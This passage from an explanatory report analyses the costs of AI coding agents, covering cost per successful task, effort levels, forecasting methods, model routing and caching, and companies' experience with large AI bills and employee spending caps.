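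A model can also pass all five runs and still fail often later. One that succeeds only 55% of the time will pass five in a row about one time in twenty.

All three upgrades also involve the same Microsoft toolkit, so they may not represent code upgrades in general, and more runs of the same scenarios would not fix that. The models ran at their default settings, and the default amount of reasoning can differ between models. The test therefore shows how the models compare when a user changes nothing, but not how they would compare with the same amount of reasoning.

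### Cost per success

A cheap attempt that fails may have to be repeated. The usual way to allow for this is to divide the average cost of an attempt by the success rate:

cost per success = average cost per attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed

For Microsoft's code upgrades, with "completion" counted as success, this gives:

| | Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost of 15 runs | $8.25 | $30.15 |
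| Successful runs | 9 | 15 |
| Cost per success | $0.92 | $2.01 |

The cost ratio between the models falls from 3.7 to 2.2. Sonnet 4.6 remains cheaper by this measure even though 40% of its runs failed.

Sonnet 4.6's average of $0.92 per success doesn't describe its costs well because the formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. Five of its six failures came from the one upgrade it never got right, and repeating that job would probably have produced the same mistake. In the other two scenarios it succeeded in nine runs out of ten, so a success there cost roughly $0.61 if its runs cost about the same in every scenario.

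The formula also leaves out the time it takes someone to notice that a run has failed. If each failure costs more than $1.64 in staff time, or about two minutes at $50 an hour, Sonnet 5 becomes the cheaper model for these upgrades. Noticing that a project has the wrong version number could easily take longer.

Even the successful runs did not finish the upgrade. Neither model ever produced a correct configuration, because the upgrades required changes to the project's build system and settings that were not in the documentation. Microsoft identified seven such changes that neither model could find on its own. If success means an upgrade that needs no further work, the cost per success cannot be calculated for either model. Suppose a developer needs an hour at $50 to finish the upgrade after either one. The full cost would then be $50.92 with Sonnet 4.6 and $52.01 with Sonnet 5, a difference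 of 2%.

Better instructions might matter more than the choice of model. In September, Microsoft's *Your work might not need the smartest model* (2026) reported new tests of Sonnet 4.6 on SharePoint Framework upgrades. With an added instruction about command-line tools, it scored 98% on an upgrade to version 1.22.0, at $1.03 per run. With a prepared set of instructions for SharePoint upgrades, it scored 98% on an upgrade to version 1.22.2, at $0.92 per run. These runs cost about half as much as Sonnet 5's did in July. The team didn't test Sonnet 5 with the same help, so it may have improved too. The team also has a reason to favour this conclusion, because Mastykarz's job includes improving how agents work with Microsoft's products. However, Sonnet 4.6 had previously failed five times in a row on the same kind of task as the upgrade to version 1.22.0.

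On architecture, where both models passed 75% of the time, a success cost $0.72 on Sonnet 4.6 and $0.63 on Sonnet 5. If the quality scores are read as the share of usable designs that met the standard, Sonnet 4.6 produced a good design in 67.5% of its runs and Sonnet 5 in 58.5%. The saving then disappears, because a good design cost about $0.80 on either model.

### A test with much harder tasks

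Google's *Android Bench 2.0*, another independent measurement, gives agents 30 long programming tasks, such as converting an existing app to Android or replacing a library throughout a large project. Each agent attempts every task five times. Sonnet 5, running in Claude Code, cost an average of $283.70 to run through the full set once, or $9.46 per task. This is more than six times its cost per task on the Artificial Analysis index.

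Sonnet 5 passed only two of the 30 tasks (6.7%), so each success cost about $142. That figure is very imprecise because there were so few successes. Google gives a range of 1.3% to 13.3% for the pass rate, which puts the cost per success between about $70 and $730. Opus 5.5 costs twice as much per token for input and output, but running it on the same set cost $215.40 and it passed 32.7%, or about $22 per success.

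Android Bench counts a task as passed only if the result meets every requirement. On its partial-progress measure, Sonnet 5's attempts were on average 60% of the way to a complete solution. Some of the unfinished attempts may have saved a developer work, while others may have taken longer to repair than to redo. The cost per success includes no credit for partial work.

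## How can a team forecast and lower the cost of its agents?

A team can forecast its agents' costs by running a sample of its own tasks and budgeting on the average cost per task, including the rare runs that cost many times the usual amount. It can lower those costs by reducing the effort level, moving to a newer model or giving easy tasks to a cheaper one. Half-price batch processing and shorter contexts can also save money, but either can raise the bill if it stops the cache from working.

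### What the task description changes

Bai and colleagues found that agents are poor at predicting their own token use. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, the Stanford researcher Smékal (2026) measured how far a team can control and predict that use from outside. Smékal tested one model, Kimi K3, on five tasks from SWE-bench Verified. He wrote twelve descriptions of each task and ran each description 15 times at each of three effort levels (low, high and max), for a total of 2,700 runs.

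The full description had eight sections, including a user story (who needs the change and why), a list of requirements, and acceptance scenarios (concrete cases the repaired program must handle). Nine other versions left out one or more sections. Another contained only the output of the failing tests, which a hurried programmer might paste in. The last gave the agent the solution and instructions to apply it. Runs with this last version cost 5% to 19% as much as runs with the full description. Smékal left them out of the main analysis because real descriptions rarely contain the answer.

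Cutting the full description down to the user story raised the cost by 29.7% on average and the number of turns by 16.4%. The average is imprecise because there were only five tasks, and Smékal's 90% interval for the cost increase runs from 5% to 59%. The cost rose by between 13% and 24% on four tasks and by 115% on the fifth. Removing the acceptance scenarios increased the number of turns by 7%, and no other single section had a clear effect when removed. Removing the requirements or the success criteria, which describe the same behaviour in general terms, made no measurable difference. Examples of what should work seem to be the most useful thing to include.

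A typical run cost $0.117 at low effort and $0.561 at max. A 30% increase on the higher figure is about 17 cents, the cost of 12 seconds of a developer's time at $50 an hour. For a one-off task this small, a longer description is unlikely to save enough on tokens to cover the time spent writing it. A longer description makes more sense for a prompt that an agent will run hundreds of times, or when a vague one leads to the wrong result.

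The effort level affected cost much more than the description did. Max effort cost 4.8 times as much as low effort. Overall, the agents solved four of the tasks at least 98% of the time and the fifth 86% of the time, so the tasks were too easy to show how much extra effort helps on hard ones. But on one task, low-effort agents with the least structured description succeeded only 47% of the time, compared with 99% at the higher effort levels.

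### How predictable the cost is

When Smékal repeated a run without changing anything, the cost typically varied by a factor of 1.34. If the typical run costs $1, about two thirds of runs should cost between 75 cents and $1.34. No description noticeably changed the spread.

The two experiments roughly agree on how much the cost of an ordinary run varies. A spread of 1.34 implies that the most expensive of four runs costs about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest, and Bai and colleagues found that this ratio was about two on average. The 30-fold differences they reported were extremes.

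The more hopeful result is about forecasting. Smékal assumed that the settings keep roughly the same cost ratios from task to task, so that a single trial run is enough to set the level for a new one:

predicted cost = cost of the trial run × (usual cost of the chosen setting ÷ usual cost of the trial's setting)

If max effort usually costs 4.8 times as much as low effort, and a low-effort trial of a new task costs 20 cents, the forecast for max effort is 96 cents. Smékal tested the method on five tasks, predicting the cost of each using ratios learned from the other four.

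| Trial runs of the new task | Cost of the trials | Typical error | Multiple of the forecast that covers 90% of settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 161% | – |
| 1 | $0.11 | 36% | 1.9 |
| 3 | $0.34 | 29% | 1.8 |
| 10 | $1.13 | 25% | 1.7 |

Most of the improvement comes from the first trial. At a fixed effort level, predicted and actual cost had a correlation of 0.72 with one trial, compared with 0.39 at best for the agents' own estimates in Bai and colleagues' experiment. To be fairly safe, a team would still have to budget $1.82 for the task with the 96-cent forecast.

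That comparison favours the trial run, because it does the task while the agents had to estimate the cost beforehand. If the trial solves the problem, as low-effort runs usually did here, a one-off task no longer needs a forecast. The method is more useful for recurring jobs, or for working out what a different setting would cost. The comparison also covers just one model and five tasks, and Sonnet 5 may have more extreme runs. In Microsoft's test, one run used 47 times the typical number of tokens.

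### Forecasting a team's own workload

A team first draws tasks at random from its recent work, including those that went badly, because hand-picked examples tend to be cleaner than real work. It then runs each task several times with the model, effort level and tools it plans to use, and records the cost, the number of turns and whether the result was good enough. It should define "good enough" beforehand, because people judge an expensive result more kindly once they have it.

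Given a fixed number of runs, more tasks are better than more repeats. The uncertainty of the average comes from two sources:

variance of the average = (variance between tasks ÷ number of tasks) + (variance between runs ÷ total number of runs)

In Smékal's experiment, the median cost of a task ranged from $0.11 to $1.16. On a logarithmic scale, costs varied about three times as much between tasks as between runs of the same task. With that much variation, 60 runs spread over 20 tasks would estimate the typical cost to within a factor of about 1.25, compared with about 1.6 if they were spread over four tasks. Repeating each task two or three times is still useful because it shows whether the agent succeeds consistently.

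The budget should use the average cost per run, not the median. Suppose 50 of the 60 runs cost 60 cents each, eight cost $2 each and two cost $9 each. The median is 60 cents, but the average is $1.07. A team that expects 1,000 tasks a month and budgets on the median will set aside $600 and spend about $1,070.

With that many tasks, luck alone changes the monthly total by only about 5%. The larger risk is that $9 runs are more or less common than the sample suggests. If 2% of all runs are that expensive, a sample of 60 has a 30% chance of containing none. The team should therefore set aside a reserve at first and replace the forecast with actual costs after a few weeks. It also needs a new sample whenever it switches models, because the tokenizer and the number of turns may change.

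For choosing between settings, the cost per success is the better figure.

### Lowering the effort level

The table shows Artificial Analysis' results for four settings of Sonnet 5, at current prices. The later versions of the index contain harder and longer agent tasks, so the first two rows are not comparable with the last two.

| Setting | Index version | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
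| Thinking off | 4.1.1 | 43 | $0.42 |
| Max effort | 4.1 | 53 | $1.53 |
| Low effort | 4.3.2 | 24 | $0.51 |
| High effort (the default) | 4.3 | 32 | $1.79 |

Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5 (High)* shows that the default effort level costs 3.5 times as much as low effort on the later index and scores eight points higher. Output for the whole index rises by almost the same factor, from 25 million tokens to 89 million.

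Much of the difference comes from the number of turns, which rose about sixfold from low to max effort in Artificial Analysis' launch evaluation. In a session like the 50-turn example, 10 turns cost about 20 cents and 60 turns cost $1.57, about eight times as much even with caching.

Anthropic says that, on its BrowseComp and OSWorld-Verified charts, Sonnet 5 covers a much wider range of costs and scores than Opus 4.8 and can match it on some tasks at higher effort. This supports trying Sonnet 5 at medium effort before paying for a larger model. Anthropic corrected the BrowseComp chart on launch day, and the new, better results came from software that summarised long histories and let the model call tools from code it had written. The model was the same in both charts, so a team with different software should expect a different curve.

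Whether lower effort saves money depends on what a failure costs. Suppose an agent succeeds 60% of the time at low effort and 75% at high, and each attempt costs the $0.51 and $1.79 in the table. Each success then costs $0.85 in tokens at low effort and $2.39 at high. If someone has to deal with each failure, high effort becomes cheaper overall once that work costs more than $4.61 per failure, or about five and a half minutes at $50 an hour. Low effort is therefore best suited to tasks where software can check the result, such as code with good tests.

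### Choosing a newer or rival model

A more expensive model at moderate effort can cost less per task than a cheaper one at max effort. On 24 July, Artificial Analysis found that Opus 5 at high or xhigh effort could score higher than Sonnet 5 at max, at a lower cost per task. Opus 5 costs two and a half times as much per token, so with the same mix of tokens it must have used less than 40% as many. At max effort, Opus 5 cost $2.03 per task and Sonnet 5 cost $1.53. Max is Sonnet 5's least economical level, so the finding doesn't show that Opus 5 beats Sonnet 5 at medium.

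Opus 5 also costs much less below max effort. On AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis (2026) counted an average of 103 turns per task at max effort and 76 at high. That 26% reduction in turns would cut the cost by about 37% in a session that grows like the 50-turn example.

Its successor, Opus 5.5, has lower prices and runs the 50-turn session for $1.76, compared with $1.21 on Sonnet 5 and $0.88 on Sonnet 5.5. Opus 5.5 would cost the same as Sonnet 5 if it finished the job in about 36 turns, and the same as Sonnet 5.5 if it finished in 27. Finishing in 36 turns seems achievable on difficult work. On Android Bench, Opus 5.5 cost less than Sonnet 5 for the whole set of tasks and passed almost five times as many.

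For most teams already on Sonnet 5, the simplest way to save money is to switch to Sonnet 5.5. Anthropic recommends it for well-defined everyday tasks, fixing bugs and producing documents, and says it scores two points below Opus 5.5 on GDPval-AA. The switch may require code changes, since Anthropic's documentation lists five differences that can break software written for Sonnet 5. An eight-hour day of developer time at $50 an hour costs $400. If each session costs 33 cents less, as the 50-turn session does, the team recovers that amount after about 1,200 sessions.

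The rival model Grok 4.5, which Elon Musk's SpaceXAI released in July, has the same input price as Sonnet 5 and a lower output price of $6, but its cache reads cost 50% more. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.5 (high) vs. Claude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort)* shows that Grok scored 39 on the later index at $1.04 per task, while Sonnet 5 scored 32 at $1.79. The two were level on research physics, but on AutomationBench-AA, a test of work in business software, Grok scored 58% and Sonnet 5 scored 32%.

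OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra was cheaper still. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026), Terra at max effort scored 55 in July and cost about half as much per task as GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost about a third as much as Fable 5. Terra therefore cost roughly 50 cents per task before OpenAI cut its price by 20%. Sonnet 5 scored 53 at about three times the cost. The gap was similar for quick answers. In Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Terra vs Claude Sonnet 5*, Terra at low effort scored 41 for $0.10 per task, and Sonnet 5 with thinking off scored 43 for $0.42.

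These rivals already have successors. In November, Artificial Analysis reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models made up most of the cost frontier, the group of models that no other model beats on both score and cost per task. A day later, it reported that Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored slightly higher than Gemini 4 Carbon and cost about 17% less per task. Rankings change too quickly for a team to choose a model once and keep it for a year. A team that keeps a sample of its own tasks as a test set can compare new models at low cost.

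### Sending easy tasks to a cheaper model

A team can also use routing, which means matching each task to the cheapest model that can do it. Haiku 5.5 has made routing more attractive because it costs 90% less per token than Haiku 4.5 for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic Haiku 5.5 costs 90% less than 4.5*). The saving for the same text is about 87%, because Haiku 5.5 uses the newer tokenizer, which splits text into more tokens. The model can also handle harder tasks than sorting emails. It scores 72.4% on OSWorld, a test of computer use (Aleinikov, 2026, *Claude Haiku 5.5 vs Sonnet 5.5 vs Opus 5.5*).

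The 50-turn session would cost about 12 cents on Haiku 5.5, about a tenth of the $1.21 it costs on Sonnet 5. Haiku's prices for short prompts are about a twentieth of Sonnet's, but they rise once the prompt passes 100,000 tokens, which happens at turn 42. The last nine turns cost 7 cents, more than the first 41 together, so routing to Haiku works best for jobs that stay short.

A team can try the cheaper model first and rerun the task on the more expensive one if it fails. Haiku costs 12 cents per task and Sonnet 5 costs $1.21, so if Sonnet 5 always succeeds and automatic tests detect every failure, this saves money when Haiku succeeds more than about 10% of the time. If a person has to spend two minutes checking each result, at $50 an hour, Haiku must succeed more than about 62% of the time. Most of the added cost when Haiku fails is the second check.

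The other method is to sort tasks before they start. Haiku can do this for a tiny fraction of a cent per task, but even the experts in Bai and colleagues' study could not reliably predict which tasks would be expensive. A sorting mistake can go unnoticed if the cheap model returns a plausible wrong answer.

Where possible, a team should switch models between tasks, because a new model cannot use the old one's cache. Passing a 70,000-token history to Opus 5.5 halfway through a session costs 35 cents in input tokens alone.

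### When the batch discount suits agents

Anthropic's batch service halves the price of Sonnet 5 to $1 for input and $5 for output, and customers can combine it with caching. A team with no deadline can run the larger Opus 5.5 in a batch for $2 and $10, the same price as Sonnet 5 without batching.

The batch discount suits large numbers of independent requests, such as classifying documents or grading test results. If each request has 1,000 input tokens and a 500-token reply, 10,000 of them cost $70 at the normal price and $35 in a batch.

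An agent needs the reply to each request before it can send the next, so a 50-turn session would take more than two days if each batch took an hour. The five-minute cache would also expire between turns. Without caching, the session would cost $3.58 at the half-price batch rate, about three times its normal cost of $1.21. With the one-hour cache, it could cost as little as $0.69, but only if every request arrived before the cache expired.

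Some of an agent's work can still move to a batch. For example, an agent might collect 500 customer complaints during the day and submit them as a batch to be summarised overnight. Sessions on Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's own hosting service, cannot get the batch discount.

### Shortening the context

In Smékal's experiment, output made up 2.7% of the tokens but 51.1% of the cost. Smékal concluded that reducing the number of turns saves more than trimming the input. Kimi K3's prices for fresh input, cached input and output have almost the same ratios as Sonnet 5's, but the same prices can give a different result in longer sessions. Smékal's agents began with a short prompt and typically finished in 12 to 38 turns, so they had little history to resend.

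Input matters more in Sonnet 5's results on the later index. At high effort, it averaged 44,000 output tokens per task, according to Artificial Analysis. Those cost 44 cents, about a quarter of the $1.79 total per task, and input accounted for the rest. In the 50-turn session, halving the 20,000-token opening would save 12 cents, or 10%. Finishing in 45 turns would save 16 cents, or 13%. Both are worth trying, and removing tools the agent never uses is a low-risk way to start.

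Long instructions can still be worthwhile if they save turns. In the same session, a 5,000-token guide to the company's software would cost about 6 cents and would pay for itself if the agent finished two turns earlier. Smékal found that detailed descriptions saved proportionally less at high effort, where the model reasons at length anyway, so a guide that helps at low effort may waste money at max effort.

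Removing old history is riskier because the text after the opening changes and has to be cached again. Deleting the oldest 30,000 tokens at turn 26 saves about 11 cents over the session, but doing so at turn 45 adds about 9 cents because too few turns remain to recover the cost of rewriting the cache. The agent may also have to fetch deleted material again.

It is better to keep large material out of the history in the first place. Anthropic's page-retrieval tool has a setting that limits how many tokens it adds. A limit of 25,000 tokens would reduce the research paper's cost in the 50-turn session from $1.51 to about 30 cents, but it might cut off the page that contains the answer.

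### Limiting turns and spending

A limit stops an agent that is getting nowhere, but one that is too low also stops agents that are about to succeed. Smékal first set a limit of 60 turns, which cut off 112 runs, but 108 of those succeeded when the limit was 120. The lower limit had mostly affected runs with short descriptions, since those took more turns, so it would have made short descriptions look less reliable than they were.

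Stopping an agent early can cost more than letting it continue. In the example session, the agent has cost $1.57 by turn 60, and another 20 turns would cost 83 cents. If starting again would cost $2, continuing is worthwhile if the agent has more than about a 41% chance of finishing in those 20 turns.

A team can choose the limit from its own sample by setting it above the number of turns that nearly all the successful runs took. A limit in dollars is usually better than one in turns, because late turns cost more and a single large document can be expensive at any point. Smékal also set a ceiling of $4 per run. A similar ceiling would have stopped Microsoft's longest upgrade run at less than a third of its final cost.

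When an agent reaches its limit, the software should save the work and ask a person whether to continue. If the person takes more than five minutes to answer, the cache expires. Writing the history to the cache again at turn 60 would cost about 31 cents, far less than restarting the task.

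## Did agents run up companies' bills, and does a cheaper model bring them down?

Agents ran up some of the largest AI bills of 2026, but companies made the bills worse by rewarding heavy use and letting staff use expensive models for everything. A cheaper model reduces the cost of a job unless the model needs enough extra tokens to cancel the savings. It may not reduce a company's total bill, because use has often grown faster than prices have fallen.

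### What Anthropic claimed and what Engadget inferred

Engadget's launch article described Sonnet 5 as "better at the tasks that are running up enterprise bills". It said that agents send far more requests than a person could and were responsible for most cases in which companies had spent huge parts of their budgets on tokens. It suggested that Sonnet 5 would help but "may not prevent all over-spending".

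Anthropic said in its launch post that Sonnet 5 performed close to Opus 4.8 at a lower price, and that it was much more cost-efficient at medium effort. The post doesn't mention overspending or customers' total bills. Engadget connected Sonnet 5 to companies' overspending, partly because it wrongly believed that the new tokenizer saved tokens.

Anthropic also reported that early testers saw Sonnet 5 finish complex tasks where earlier Sonnet models stopped short, and check its own work without being asked. Both behaviors are useful but take extra turns, which may help explain why Sonnet 5 cost more per task than Sonnet 4.6 in Artificial Analysis's tests. A company is more likely to save money by moving work to Sonnet 5 from Opus 4.8 than from Sonnet 4.6.

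### How strong is the evidence for huge bills?

Uber's case is the best documented, because its own executives and spokespeople described it. Its chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, told The Information that Uber had to rethink its AI spending after using up its 2026 budget in a few months, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months*. The money ran out in April, about four months into the year, so spending averaged about three times the planned rate, although that doesn't show how much Uber spent.

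Uber then limited employees to $1,500 a month for each AI coding tool. *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (Willison, 2026) quotes Bloomberg's report that the limit applies only to agentic coding software and that spending on one tool doesn't count towards the limit on another. On Sonnet 5, $1,500 pays for about 1,240 sessions like the 50-turn example, or 59 every working day, which is more than most people could supervise.

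Microsoft withdrew Claude Code licences from its engineers. Zhang Yaqi reported that the company had found some of them using $500 to $2,000 worth of tokens a month in Claude Code. Most of that range would fit within Uber's limit for a single tool. Microsoft also sells a competing product, GitHub Copilot, so it had a reason to move its engineers off Claude Code regardless of cost.

A widely repeated figure of $7,500 per employee per month comes from Ramp, a company that provides corporate cards and expense software. Landymore (2026), in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*, gives it as the average for the businesses most committed to AI. Ramp can see what its customers pay, which makes this better evidence than an anecdote, but the figure describes a very small group. Long Yue (龙玥), in *Token狂欢退潮后的企业现实*, gives more of Ramp's data, as cited by the research firm SemiAnalysis:

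| Ramp customers | AI spending per employee per year | Per month |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | about $90,000 | $7,500 |
| Top 10% | about $7,300 | about $610 |
| Median | $136 | about $11 |

The top 1% of Ramp's customers spend more than 600 times as much per employee as the median customer. Ramp's customers adopt new technology faster than most businesses, so the median for all companies is probably lower.

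The largest figure, half a billion dollars spent on Claude in one month, has the weakest support. An AI consultant told Axios that a client, a chief financial officer, had accidentally spent that much (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026). Other outlets repeated the story, but it still rests on the consultant's account of an unnamed client.

A comparison with Meta gives reason to doubt the consultant's account. Long reports that Meta's employees used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. At Opus 4.8's prices, that would cost $300 million if every token were uncached input, or about $52 million with the mix of cached and new tokens in the 50-turn session. The consultant's client would therefore have spent more in a month than Meta, one of the heaviest known users, even if Meta had saved nothing from caching.

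Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing doesn't settle the question. According to Sacra, which profiles private companies, no customer made up more than 10% of Anthropic's revenue, or roughly $3.3 billion, in the first nine months of 2026. That rules out a client that spent $500 million every month, but not one that spent that much in a single month.

SemiAnalysis spoke to more than 50 companies and concluded that the press had greatly exaggerated the problem. Long cites Anthropic's documentation, which puts average spending on Claude Code at $150 to $250 per developer per month, with only 10% of users averaging more than $30 a day. The Bain consultant Jue Wang gives an example within that range, in which 20,000 developers at $200 a month each cost $4 million a month, so a company can have a serious budget problem without any extreme users.

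### Why spending outran the budgets

Companies set their 2026 budgets in 2025, before coding agents became widespread. Willison argues that Uber's overspending was therefore unsurprising, since nobody could have predicted how popular the tools would become. Wang told the Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, that clients' token costs had been doubling "almost every other month". Doubling every two months would raise a monthly bill of $4 million to $256 million in a year. No company could sustain that for long, but even six months of it would multiply a bill by eight.

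Some companies encouraged the growth. Uber ranked its software engineers by how much they used AI tools, and Meta considered AI use in performance reviews. Meta also had a leaderboard called "Claudeconomics" that tracked its 250 heaviest users. According to Long, employees competed for titles such as "Token Legend" by having agents spend hours on pointless research, and the top user consumed about 280 billion tokens in 30 days. On Sonnet 5, that many tokens would cost at least $56,000, which is the price if all of them were cache reads.

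Ranking employees by tokens is especially wasteful with agents. An employee who lets a 50-turn session run to 100 turns is credited with 3.4 times as many tokens, whether or not the extra turns produce anything. Splitting the work into shorter sessions would save the company money but lower the employee's rank. Amazon and Meta have since dropped their leaderboards. Zhang reports that Amazon did so after finding that employees were using large amounts of computing power to move up the ranking. Box, which stores and manages business files, never had a leaderboard, and its chief executive, Aaron Levie, said this was why it hadn't encouraged the wrong behaviour.

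Companies also began paying for AI by use instead of through fixed licences, and *Why AI Spending Is Soaring* (Daly, 2026) attributes rising bills to this change. The difference can be large. Willison used about $1,000 worth of tokens a month from each of Anthropic and OpenAI but paid each company only $100, because individual subscriptions cost much less than the tokens they include. Large companies such as Uber can no longer buy those plans, so the same usage by one of their employees would cost ten times as much.

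Many employees also used a more expensive model than they needed. Wang said that companies defaulted to Opus for everything, including writing emails.

*The Tokenpocalypse Is Here* (Cox, 2026) describes a leaked recording of a meeting at the consulting firm Accenture. In it, Justice Kwak, who leads the firm's strategy for AI agents, said that some internal data showed non-engineers driving token use. One common example was turning PDF documents into presentation slides. This weakens the idea that programmers alone caused the large bills, but agents may still have contributed. Software that reads a long document, creates slides and corrects them may well be an agent, and it resends the document at every turn.

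SemiAnalysis estimates that coding still provides more than 70% of the annual recurring revenue of both OpenAI and Anthropic. The evidence therefore supports Engadget's view that agents drove much of the spending, but they would have cost less without leaderboards and with a cheaper default model.

### Does a lower price reduce spending?

The answer depends on how much more people use when the price falls. Economists call this the price elasticity of demand. If the elasticity is constant and has the value E, then:

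new use ÷ old use = (old price ÷ new price)^E

new spending ÷ old spending = (old price ÷ new price)^(E − 1)

When E is below 1, a price cut lowers spending because use grows too little to offset it. Spending stays the same when E is 1 and rises when E is above 1.

Suppose a company would spend $90,000 a month on Sonnet 5 at the cancelled prices of $3 and $15. The table shows its bill at the actual prices of $2 and $10.

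| Elasticity | Change in token use | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | $60,000 |
| 0.5 | +22% | $73,500 |
| 1 | +50% | $90,000 |
| 2 | +125% | $135,000 |

The last row is an example of the Jevons paradox. In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain's coal consumption had soared even though James Watt's steam engine used coal more efficiently. Each unit of power needed less coal, but people used so much more power that they burned more coal overall. Similarly, each AI token costs less, but a company may use so many more tokens that it spends more in total.

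Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, argues that this is already happening. In a blog post that Rogelberg quotes, Slok wrote that companies respond to cheaper tokens by running more agents and automating more work. Rogelberg also cites a June report by Bain, which found that the cost of tokens halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while consumption grew by 450%. Use was therefore 5.5 times as high at half the price:

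5.5 × 0.5 = 2.75

A company that followed this pattern exactly would have gone from spending $100,000 to spending $275,000.

These figures show that spending rose while prices fell, but not that the lower prices caused the rise. Companies also upgraded their AI tools that year, and the new tools would have used more tokens at any price. The effect of the price cut depends on an elasticity that nobody has measured:

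- If the elasticity was 0.5, halving the price raised use by only 41%, and other causes account for the rest of the growth. Without the price cut, the bill would have been 3.9 times as large as before instead of 2.75 times, so the cut saved customers money.
- If the elasticity was 2, halving the price quadrupled use. Without the cut, the bill would have been only 1.4 times as large as before, so the cut led customers to spend twice as much as they otherwise would have.

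According to the Silicon Data Token Expenditure Index, which Rogelberg also cites, the price of a token has fallen by more than 90% since 2023, and spending on language models has doubled since late 2025. These two figures can't be combined in the same way, because they cover different periods.

A company gains from higher spending if the extra work is worth more than it costs. The Jevons paradox is mainly a problem for finance departments that expect a cheaper model to lower the bill by itself.

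### What switching to Sonnet 5 can save

A company can ensure some savings by giving the same work to a cheaper model. Long describes a travel technology company with 1,500 employees and AI spending of nearly $10 million a year, which changed the default Claude model for all employees from Opus to Sonnet but still lets them select Opus. An aerospace and defence manufacturer went further and turned Opus 4.8 off.

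Suppose a company spends $1 million a month on Opus 4.8 and moves half of that work to Sonnet 5. If both models use the same number of tokens, the moved work costs 60% less and the bill falls to $700,000. If the moved work costs only 15% less, as in Artificial Analysis's tests at max effort, the bill falls to $925,000.

Growth in AI use can quickly cancel either saving. If the company uses AI for 20% more work, its bill is $840,000 in the first case and $1.11 million in the second, and the second bill is more than it paid before the switch. For one of Wang's clients whose costs double every two months, even the 30% saving would be gone in about a month.

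### Uber's account of its savings

In August, Naga announced that Uber had brought its AI costs under control without restricting access, and said costs had gone down as adoption accelerated. The number of employees using the most advanced AI tools had quadrupled, and the cost per token had fallen. Naga credited better prompt caching, a change to the default model and tests of how efficient new models were. Engineers could also see what their AI use was costing per hour.

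The measures are sensible, and the previous section covers most of them as ways to lower an agent's costs. The claim about access needs some qualification because Uber had introduced its $1,500 limit only months earlier. Naga also didn't disclose whether Uber was using more or less computing than before, so the announcement doesn't show that the total bill fell.

With four times as many users, total spending falls only if the average per user drops by more than 75%. Suppose 1,000 engineers each spent $1,000 a month, or $1 million in total. They cut this to $800 each, and 3,000 colleagues who use AI less start spending $200 each. The average falls by 65%, from $1,000 to $350, but the total rises to $1.4 million. Part of the fall in the average comes from adding lighter users, which doesn't reduce spending on the original engineers' work.

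Cost per token is an even less reliable measure of an agent's efficiency, because long sessions consist mostly of cheap cache reads. In the example session on Sonnet 5, a million tokens cost 35 cents on average over 50 turns and 28 cents over 100. If an agent took 100 turns to do the same work instead of 50, its cost per token would fall by 19%, but the work would cost almost three times as much. Uber's caching and default model may have saved money, but cost per finished task or the total bill would be better evidence.

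Uber also has trouble measuring what it gets for its AI spending. In May, its president and chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said it was "very hard to draw a line" between the company's AI statistics and more useful features for consumers.

### The case for and against caps

Most of the companies SemiAnalysis spoke to had set hard limits on AI use. AT&T has restricted some employees' access to GitHub Copilot, and Walmart has capped the use of its internal agent.

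In October, Apple also lowered the daily AI spending limit for some engineers from $300 to $200 and was planning further cuts, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Apple Cuts Employee Budgets For AI Usage in Move to Reduce Spending* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report. Slashdot's *Apple Is Putting Employees On an AI Budget* (2026) adds that Apple was considering limits as low as $100, that some teams had only $25 a day, and that the company was encouraging employees to use cheaper models or ones that run on their own devices.

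Cox (2026) reported in *Accenture Tells Employees They Can Now Spend Only $29 on Claude* that the firm had set a limit of $29 a month, when some employees had been spending as much as $1,000. Anything above $29 comes out of the budget of the employee's project, according to Stan (2026) in *Accenture caps staff Claude spending at $29 a month*. Accenture told Forbes that it had not put a firm limit on anyone's access and that the $29 "was used to demonstrate one part of the funding approach", as quoted by Waterschoot (2026) in *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment*. The two accounts are compatible if projects readily approve the extra money, but Waterschoot also cites a report that one employee lost access entirely.

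The last column of the table converts each limit into 50-turn sessions on Sonnet 5, at $1.21 each. Apple's figure assumes 21 working days.

| Company | Limit per person | Sessions per month |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, some engineers | $200 a day | about 3,470 |
| Workday and Stripe | about $2,000 a month | about 1,650 |
| Uber | $1,500 a month per coding tool | about 1,240 |
| A large pharmaceutical company | $500 a month, or $1,000 on request | about 410 |
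| An aerospace and defence manufacturer | $250 a month | about 210 |
| Accenture | $29 a month, then project budgets | about 24 |
| Databricks, engineers | none | – |

The limits vary so much that companies clearly don't agree on what an employee's AI use is worth. Willison calculates that an Uber engineer with two tools could spend up to $36,000 a year, about 11% of the $330,000 median pay for Uber's software engineers in the United States. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, suggested a much higher ratio when he said that something was wrong if a $500,000 engineer wasn't using $250,000 in tokens. Nvidia profits when companies use more AI, so Huang has an interest in encouraging them to spend more.

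The main argument for a cap is that it protects a company from its most expensive users, no matter why they spend so much. Landymore mentions one employee who used more than $150,000 worth of tokens in a month. Uber's limit for one tool would have cut that by 99%. A cap also gives employees, who don't pay for the tokens themselves, a reason to pick a cheaper model or stop an agent that is getting nowhere.

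The main argument against caps is that they also stop valuable work. At Uber's median pay, an engineer costs $27,500 a month, so $1,500 of AI use pays for itself if it saves a little over one working day. A uniform cap sets the same limit for everyone, even though an engineer who saves five days should be allowed to spend more and one who saves nothing should spend less. Some heavy users at the aerospace manufacturer reached their monthly limit in the first four days, and the company may have lost more from their waiting than it saved on tokens.

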